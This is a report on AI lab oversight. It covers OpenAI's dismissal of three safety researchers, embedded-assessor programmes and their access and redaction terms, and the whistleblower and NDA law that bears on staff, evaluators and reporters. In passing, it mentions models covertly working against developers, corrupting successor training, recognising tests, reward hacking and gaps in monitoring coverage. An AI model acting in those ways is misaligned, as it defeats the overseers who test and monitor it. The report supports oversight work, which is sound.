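After the exit agreements, which restricted people who had left, the next major dispute was about what current staff could share. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

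OpenAI has explained only in general terms why it fired three safety researchers. It first said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct that included clear policy violations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

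The three researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

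On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it they denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

These accounts don't settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a separate valid complaint against each person, and Korbak could have been doing his job while also giving METR something he shouldn't have. Or the company could have used small breaches as an excuse to remove people it found inconvenient. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know which policies each person broke, what information they shared and with whom. OpenAI had disclosed none of this when the letter appeared. Employers often say little about dismissals, sometimes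 for good legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it has no case.

The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI carried out and discussed the firings was making current employees "afraid to speak". Their letter is the main evidence for this, and they are not neutral. But staff could become more cautious even if the firings were entirely justified. An engineer who knows that the company fired METR's contact, but doesn't know what he did wrong, can't tell which of her own conversations with METR are safe. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell an assessor, without discussing the three cases.

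In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on the researchers' innocence. OpenAI itself investigated them, decided that they were guilty and chose how much of the evidence to release.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which was among the assessors it announced in November. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has limited assessors' access, and the answer depends on what an assessor would need.

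### What an assessor can learn from inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough:

- A model may do its worst damage inside the company before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as how staff respond when it misbehaves.
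- The model may recognise that someone is testing it.

An embedded assessor can examine earlier versions of a model and see how the company uses them. She can also read records of the model's ordinary work, which show how it behaves when there is no test for it to detect.

Suppose an outside tester stages 100 harmful actions and a company's monitoring catches 95. That result is correct for the monitored AI agents, but the tester has no way to know how many of the company's agents are monitored. An embedded assessor might hear from an engineer that one team runs its agents on separate software, and then find that the monitoring covers only 60% of the company's agents. If all the agents misbehave equally often, the monitoring would catch about 57% of harmful actions.

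Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that embedding assessors also has advantages for the company. Assessors who work in its offices can use sensitive systems under physical security, and if they already know those systems, they can help sooner after an incident. On-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, although inspectors in those industries don't need an invitation.

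Companies have reasonable objections. An assessor who walks around an office may come across secrets unrelated to her work, or find something improper that creates legal trouble. The work also takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with supervision, careful terms and a designated liaison.

### The proposed terms

Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree on the terms before work begins. They group them under four headings:

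- Access rights. Assessors should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessors what that reason is.
- Security and information handling. The company can vet assessors, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take out of the building.
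- Independence. Assessors should be able to consider all the relevant information and reach their own conclusions.
- Legal protections. The paper also recommends clear procedures for any disclosure that the law compels.

Comparing assessors with a senior safety researcher gives "employee-like access" a fairly precise meaning. Otherwise, a company could give them the same access as a new employee in marketing, who probably knows less about training than METR does, and still tell them very little.

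The assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company may redact only information that meets a narrow definition of sensitive, and the assessor should keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. The company should make a senior employee responsible for its response and say publicly which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns should go to its board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues think the worst concerns should go to a government body if nothing else has worked.

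These terms require much more from companies than earlier assessments did. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it sent one person for three weeks. That was useful as a pilot, but Anthropic changes its models and internal systems all the time, so findings from March may be a poor guide to its safeguards in September.

### The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first to make a public promise. Charnock and colleagues quote his statement that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, in what was to be an ongoing arrangement. He considered such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but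 made no equivalent commitment.

Later in September, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was to allow time to fix findings before publication. Setting priorities is sensible when assessors are scarce, but an employee with real freedom to investigate might decide that the biggest problem lies outside all four areas.

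On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Anthropic had also signed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

### What the four assessors will do

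The four organisations have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring.
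- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an outside assessment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't a fourth independent check on the company's claims.

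If Apollo's six people work full time, they will have about 500 working days between them. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had 18 between them. The extra time should allow Apollo to repeat failed tests and follow up surprising results, which the earlier team rarely had time to do. This is still less than the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so they may include one or two holidays.

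### Scope and the working environment

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. The value of this access depends largely on how much OpenAI shares. In the first stage, Apollo will receive "selected" models and checkpoints, along with the relevant training data and records.

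One claim Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A limited sample could disprove this claim but never fully establish it. If there had been five attempts and Apollo saw a random tenth of the records, it would have about a 59% chance of missing all five. The risk would be greater if OpenAI chose the records and unintentionally picked a week with few or no attempts.

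METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it goes, but its scope is narrower, covering only the largest training run. That run is a reasonable place to start because its model may have the most dangerous abilities. METR's first assessment would not cover a problem that arose in a smaller run.

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would also require a specific reason for each refusal. The public list is still an improvement, because a company that refuses an obvious request will have to explain itself to readers.

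Transluce's staff will work in temporary space at OpenAI's offices, on devices OpenAI provides. This protects OpenAI's secrets, as the proposed terms recommend. It may also let OpenAI see Transluce's own tools and tests in use, which is the privacy problem Bucknall and colleagues described.

### Conversations with staff

OpenAI closely controls conversations between its staff and outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors can talk to employees whom the company has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

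This clause is the most likely to keep people quiet. An employee with an awkward fact usually wants to find out whether it matters before her manager knows she raised it. Under this rule she can't unless she is already on the list, and she will remember that Korbak lost his job after talking to METR. The people on the list may know a system best, but they may also have built it and be the most confident that it works.

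OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This helps when an assessor knows whom to ask for, but does little for engineers she has never heard of.

Under a second rule, Apollo can publish information based on employee discussions only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that the company confirms it as an official statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

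Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off monitoring for three weeks in October. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo can't get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI might confirm it, perhaps after correcting the dates. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, and readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring.

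A good argument for this rule is that employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes know only part of a story, so a formal statement is more reliable. The company also can't blame a junior engineer if the statement turns out to be false. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm something true, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the employee was right.

Under the same rule, METR and Redwood could not have reported the researcher's remark about agents learning to collaborate without OpenAI's confirmation or evidence about training, which was outside the scope of their inquiry.

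An assessor could ask every employee the same follow-up question, "Where could I see that for myself?" She could then request a record instead of relying on a remark she can't publish, and if OpenAI refused to provide the record, she could report the refusal. This also protects the employee, because she can base a finding on logs without naming the person who suggested looking at them.

Transluce's summary of its terms includes no promise to protect assessors from lawsuits, and legal protection isn't among the six headings in OpenAI's published protocols. The summary also includes no promise that employees who speak honestly to an assessor will keep their jobs, though the law protects some disclosures regardless of the contract. After October, a promise of job protection might do more to encourage employees to talk than a longer list of approved names.

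### Disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

This closely follows the terms proposed by Charnock and colleagues, who name the same committee as a suitable place to take unresolved concerns. The committee will also get Transluce's complete findings without redactions, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a bad result from it. But the committee belongs to the foundation's board, and no government body or outside arbitrator is involved. If the committee sides with the managers, Transluce can only tell readers that the restrictions affected its conclusions.

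OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate concerns, but a company could use the same power to keep out its sharpest critic on vague security grounds. It would help if Transluce published the number of people rejected, so that readers had some way to judge whether this had happened.

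OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a former assessor can't take certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues list these periods mainly as a way to protect the company, because an assessor could take its secrets to a competitor. A well-chosen period could also protect readers, because an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to write a lenient report.

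Money creates similar conflicts. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might get another offer has more to lose from annoying OpenAI than a nonprofit does.

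### Publication and delay

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its older agreements with outside testers, which were much stricter than Transluce's terms.

| | Contract excerpts, 2025 | Transluce's terms, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The terms themselves | Confidential | Transluce has summarised them and will document its working conditions in the final report |
| Permission to publish | OpenAI must approve in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
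| Results from unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agrees in writing | Transluce can't publish results from internal-only models |

Under the 2025 terms, testers couldn't publish anything without OpenAI's approval. The new terms don't let OpenAI block a whole report in the same way. Apollo's agreement also rules out redacting material simply because it is unfavourable, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues propose. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

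In practice, OpenAI may still have the final say over much of the evidence, though not over the overall verdict. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. The agreements call these requests, but OpenAI's executives or its oversight committee make the final decision in a dispute over Transluce's redactions.

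The rule on internal-only models comes closest to a veto. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish findings only about released models. If it finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but miss deception in an internal one, the Safety and Security Committee will see both findings and the public will see only the first.

This restriction also weakens one of the main arguments for embedding assessors, that they can examine models no customer has used. OpenAI might reply that results from an internal model could reveal its abilities to competitors. That would justify removing scores and technical details, but not preventing Transluce from writing, "OpenAI's tests missed deceptive behaviour in an internal model," which tells a competitor almost nothing.

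Under the 2025 contract, a model stopped counting as non-public once OpenAI released it. If Transluce's agreement works the same way, Transluce might be able to publish a finding about an internal model after the model is released. Transluce doesn't say whether its agreement works this way, and this would be worth settling before the follow-up assessment planned for early 2027.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for delaying publication so that the company can respond to findings. This is ordinary good practice for a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that training rewarded deception, because readers can't exploit that and other developers may be making the same mistake. Either delay needs a fixed end date.

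### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Transluce writes that its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had, but is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce has no obvious reason to play down its own project, so its statement is better evidence of the limits on its access than a critic's opinion.

One critic, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal messages OpenAI's staff send on Slack. An assessor with access to those messages could see what employees worry about when nobody is interviewing them. She would also see many secrets and private remarks, so a company might reasonably offer only the channels where staff discuss safety.

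Korbak made a similar criticism in November, writing that embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose if OpenAI brings in outsiders for one defined task and doesn't let them see what an employee sees. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows from the Hugging Face inquiry what outside investigators tend to ask for.

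OpenAI defends the programme as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a follow-up that is supposed to have broader and deeper access, which gives some support to that expectation.

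The lack of an official standard does not fully excuse the missing clauses. OpenAI could have started from the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum had already outlined, or from the detailed recommendations that Charnock and colleagues had published. Altman also made his promise without waiting for an official standard.

Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible assessors, but thought it had not met Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right. The November agreements are better than OpenAI's 2025 contracts in almost every respect that outsiders can compare, but assessors, unlike employees, still need permission for each new staff member they talk to.

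The first complaint from an assessor came within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether its safeguards would detect it if they did. Researchers at Nightingale also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive conclusion.

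Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Under the 2025 contract terms, which made the agreement itself confidential, Apollo would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to tell anyone what it couldn't examine.

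## What confidentiality terms cannot lawfully prevent

Apollo's contract let it speak out, but people without that permission have to rely on the law. Several laws override confidentiality terms, but most protect only certain people who report certain problems to certain recipients. In the United States, they usually protect reports to a government official, a lawyer or someone inside the company, and almost never reports to a journalist.

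An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet. Thomas Le Bonniec listened to recordings from Apple's Siri for a subcontractor and believed they violated users' privacy. His contract threatened unspecified damages if he shared confidential information outside work. "I thought I may end up broke for the rest of my life," he said in *‘It’s concerning’: Tech firms are using NDAs to illegally muzzle whistleblowers* (Willmer and Weinstein, 2023). He went public anyway, and Apple made changes to Siri.

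### Journalists

In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was helping a Republican campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him as their source. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and printed his name, and his employer fired him the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not exempt newspapers from the ordinary law on broken promises. Cohen eventually won $200,000.

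The newspapers had promised to protect a source, which is a more sympathetic cause than protecting a company. But the Court reasoned that any limits on what they could publish were "self-imposed", and so are the limits on a reporter who signs an AI company's NDA. Cohen sued for money after publication, so the case didn't decide whether a judge could have stopped the articles.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is much more favourable to the press. Somebody illegally recorded a phone call in which a Pennsylvania teachers' union official talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. A man who said he had found the tape in his mailbox gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the union officials couldn't sue Vopper for damages, because he had taken no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast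 something of public concern. The Court left open whether the same protection would extend to trade secrets.

A reporter who has signed no confidentiality agreement and receives a leaked safety memo is in roughly the same position as the radio host in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), even if the leaker broke an NDA. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the host when he broadcast an illegally recorded call about a public issue, since he had no part in recording it. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal court in Michigan refused to stop a website owner from publishing Ford's internal documents. He had no confidentiality agreement with Ford, although he had reason to know that employees had leaked the documents improperly.

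If the reporter signs an NDA and then sees the memo during an office tour, her position is closer to that of the newspapers in *Cohen*. The company's case is simple because she made a promise and broke it. She could argue that enforcing the promise would be against public policy, for instance because the promise hid a crime, but she would need a judge to agree.

Signing an NDA could also make it much riskier for a reporter to publish a later leak. Common Paper's form exempts information the recipient properly received from someone else, but an employee who leaks a memo has no right to share it, so the company could argue that the NDA still covers the memo. The company might lose, but the reporter would still have to pay a lawyer to defend the article.

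The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive is more generous. It requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim if the person disclosed the information in exercising freedom of expression, including media freedom, or revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Neither exception requires the person to go to an official first. But the exceptions apply to the directive's trade secret remedies and do not declare NDAs void, so a reporter who signed one might still face a contract claim under national law.

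### Product reviewers

The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses that forbid customers to review a product or penalise them for doing so. It applies to form contracts, which are standard terms that a business uses when selling or leasing something and that an individual has no real chance to negotiate. It doesn't cover employment contracts.

The Act most clearly protects a person who pays for a chatbot and accepts the standard terms. The company can't forbid her to write that the chatbot's answers are bad. An invited reviewer has a weaker claim because she usually gets the model free before it goes on sale, so the company may not be selling or leasing her anything. The Act also lets contracts protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It probably wouldn't have freed Willison from his GPT-5 NDA, or the Sora artists from the rule that OpenAI had to approve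 their outputs.

After the launch, an invited reviewer can buy a subscription and test the product as an ordinary customer. The NDA may still cover what she learned during the preview, so it helps to keep notes from the preview separate from notes on the later testing.

Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers in its terms that they could not publish reviews or performance test results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a court barred the company from using this language.

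The ruling covered ordinary software licences, including those held by professional testers. But it came from a state trial court and rested largely on deception, because the company had called its demands "rules and regulations", which might have led customers to think the law required them. A company that plainly described a ban on performance tests as its own contract term could try to argue that the ruling doesn't apply. The 2016 Act gives individual consumers firmer protection, but a business that negotiates its own licence still has little to rely on except arguments like New York's.

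### Employees and contractors

The SEC forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to its staff, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. Willmer and Weinstein counted 17 enforcement actions between 2015 and April 2023 over improper agreements. The fines were small for large companies. Without admitting wrongdoing, the government contractor KBR paid $130,000 and the cash-handling company Brink's paid $400,000.

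The SEC concluded that Activision Blizzard, a games company, undermined the agency's whistleblower protection rule by requiring former staff to notify the company before answering an agency's request for information, even though most of its exit agreements let people report to the SEC. OpenAI requires Apollo to notify it of any contact from an employee who isn't on the approved list. A similar condition on conversations with the SEC would probably be illegal, but the rule doesn't cover conversations with Apollo because it is a private organisation.

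The SEC's rule helps an employee of an AI company only if the company might also have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about the safety of its products.

Trade secret law has a broader exception. Since 2016 a federal statute has protected individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The statute also protects them if they include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from someone who didn't get the notice.

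The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee show a confidential memo to her lawyer before deciding what to do. But the statute mentions only trade secret claims, so a company might still sue her for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation of law, and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

California's SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a "covered employee" from reporting certain problems to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

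Covered employees are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A warning about the Hugging Face break-in might well not have met this threshold. But covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. An engineer who knows the company skipped a promised test may therefore be protected even if she can't show a catastrophic risk.

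An employee who alleges retaliation has to show only that her report contributed to the developer's decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This could change the outcome of a disputed dismissal. The rule wouldn't protect someone fired merely for talking to METR, as Korbak says he was, because METR isn't on the list of recipients.

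Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Contractors don't count as covered employees.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office. An evaluator or a reporter could do so, but the Act does not stop a company from suing them for breaking an NDA.

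In New York, an older law protects current and former employees and individual contractors in any industry. Section 740 of the state's labour law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, lets them report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if it breaks no law, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, they normally have to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect someone to destroy the evidence. Section 740 bans retaliation but, unlike SB 53, doesn't specifically forbid contracts that prevent reports.

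The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use a similar standard nationwide. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government in advance about the danger that led to the Hugging Face incident, since federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing.

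The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would let current and former employees and independent contractors report a legal violation, a serious danger or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, and employers couldn't force the dispute into arbitration first.

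Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was referred to a committee that month. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action in its June 2026 update. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill that June. In October, three House members introduced a separate bill for whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

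Congress could also weaken employees' existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later Senate draft would also override them. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, so its employee protections might not survive, depending on the final wording of the federal law.

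The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 goes furthest in limiting confidentiality terms. Since August 2026 it has covered violations of the EU's AI Act. It protects workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others who learn of a breach through their work. They can report to their employer or to a public authority. They can also go public if an authority takes no appropriate action, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. They can't sign these rights away. The directive doesn't necessarily cover an engineer in San Francisco just because her employer sells in Europe.

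| Law | Who can use it | Protected recipients | The press? | A private evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret immunity | Any individual | Officials and lawyers, in confidence | No | No |
| SEC rule | Any individual | SEC staff | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | No | No |
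| New York labour law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, the employer | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People with a work connection to the company | The employer and public authorities | Under some conditions | Only if it runs the employer's reporting channel |

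(US labour law separately protects many employees who talk to reporters about their pay and working conditions, but this would seldom cover the safety of a model.)

Employees who talk to an embedded assessor depend on the company's permission, which is a problem for the assessment. In Europe, a company could change this by appointing the assessor to receive internal reports, since the EU whistleblower directive lets employers use an outside body for this. Reports to the assessor would then have legal protection.

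### Evaluators and the European Union

Laws written for employees are a poor fit for outside evaluators. Section 740 covers individual contractors who work for the company, but METR's staff work for METR. The proposed federal Act defines an employer partly as someone who pays for the work, and METR takes no fee.

An evaluator can use the trade secret immunity, since it covers any individual, but the contract may still restrict disclosure. Common Paper's form allows disclosures that the law *requires*, and a voluntary tip to a regulator isn't one of them. The safest solution, and one a company would find embarrassing to refuse, is a sentence in the NDA saying that nothing in it prevents either side from reporting a suspected violation or a serious public danger to a government authority.

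Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to more than US law requires. They promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a suitable evaluator. If they skip it, they must explain why to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

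The code also asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after a model goes on sale. Under its limited safe harbour, a signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules on, for example, users' data and public safety. The signatory may delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

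The AI Office has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

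An NDA is therefore a weak reason to withhold information from the AI Office, which can get the kind of access that METR has to negotiate. The public benefits less directly because officials must protect trade secrets and source code, though they can publish conclusions that reveal neither.

### What US officials can see and publish

US officials test AI models mainly through voluntary agreements with companies. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that in 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The center has completed more than 40 evaluations, often of versions with weakened safeguards. It can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time.

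The article mentions no term on what the centre may publish. The centre can evidently publish some material, because in late 2024, under its earlier name, it released joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But a federal statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises the disclosure. Freedom-of-information law also exempts confidential commercial information, so a reporter who requests the full test results will probably get little.

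President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary arrangement, focused on models' hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Officials assess the models through a classified process and share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't provide for telling the public, and it can't be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

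Classified information is even harder to publish than trade secrets. A company can agree to release its own trade secrets, but neither the company nor a sympathetic official can decide alone to publish a classified score.

The terms of the arrangement are secret too. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Gao (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials showed the details only to companies at a meeting on 4 August, and that the framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed that the government still hadn't released it. The public therefore can't check whether the framework lets officials publish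 a warning.

Whether the reviews are really voluntary is also debatable. Semafor called them "nominally voluntary", and an analyst at Georgetown University told Gao that companies couldn't really refuse once the White House decided a model threatened national security. If she is right, the government can probably get more access than the order suggests, but the public still has no right to the results.

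State officials face stricter limits on what they can publish. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from public records requests. From 2027, its Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports, but it can include only anonymised and combined information. New York's first annual report on incidents is due in 2028 and is subject to similar limits.

### A hypothetical safety failure, told to three people

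Suppose a large developer in California promises in its published safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. It skips the test on its latest model to meet a launch date, then says publicly that it ran the test. An engineer whose job is to assess such risks has signed an NDA with no exceptions, and she has a memo proving that the developer skipped the test.

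She is safest if she takes the memo to California's Attorney General. SB 53 protects her because she has good reason to think the company broke its own framework and made a false statement about it, and the company can't use the NDA to stop her. If she reports in confidence, and only to expose the violation, she also has immunity from trade secret claims. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a lawsuit would probably make the failure public. Without a lawsuit, the public might see only one more case in an annual total.

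If the employee shows the memo to an embedded assessor, she breaks no promise as long as the company has cleared her to discuss testing with the assessor. Otherwise the company could fire her or sue her for breach of contract, and neither SB 53 nor the trade secret immunity would cover the conversation. The assessor has her own NDA and may have to ask the company to confirm the memo before she can report it. The assessor could take the memo to the Attorney General in confidence, but unless her contract allows this, the company might sue her too.

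A reporter could tell the public within days, but the engineer would take the greatest risk. No US whistleblower law in the table protects her for giving a reporter the memo. A reporter who has signed nothing and didn't help obtain the memo illegally is much safer. A skipped test is plainly of public concern, and a company would struggle to show that the fact itself is a valuable trade secret. California's shield law protects reporters from contempt of court if they refuse to name a source. But if the reporter had signed an NDA at reception and learned of the skipped test during her visit, the company could sue her for breaking her promise, as Cohen sued the newspapers.

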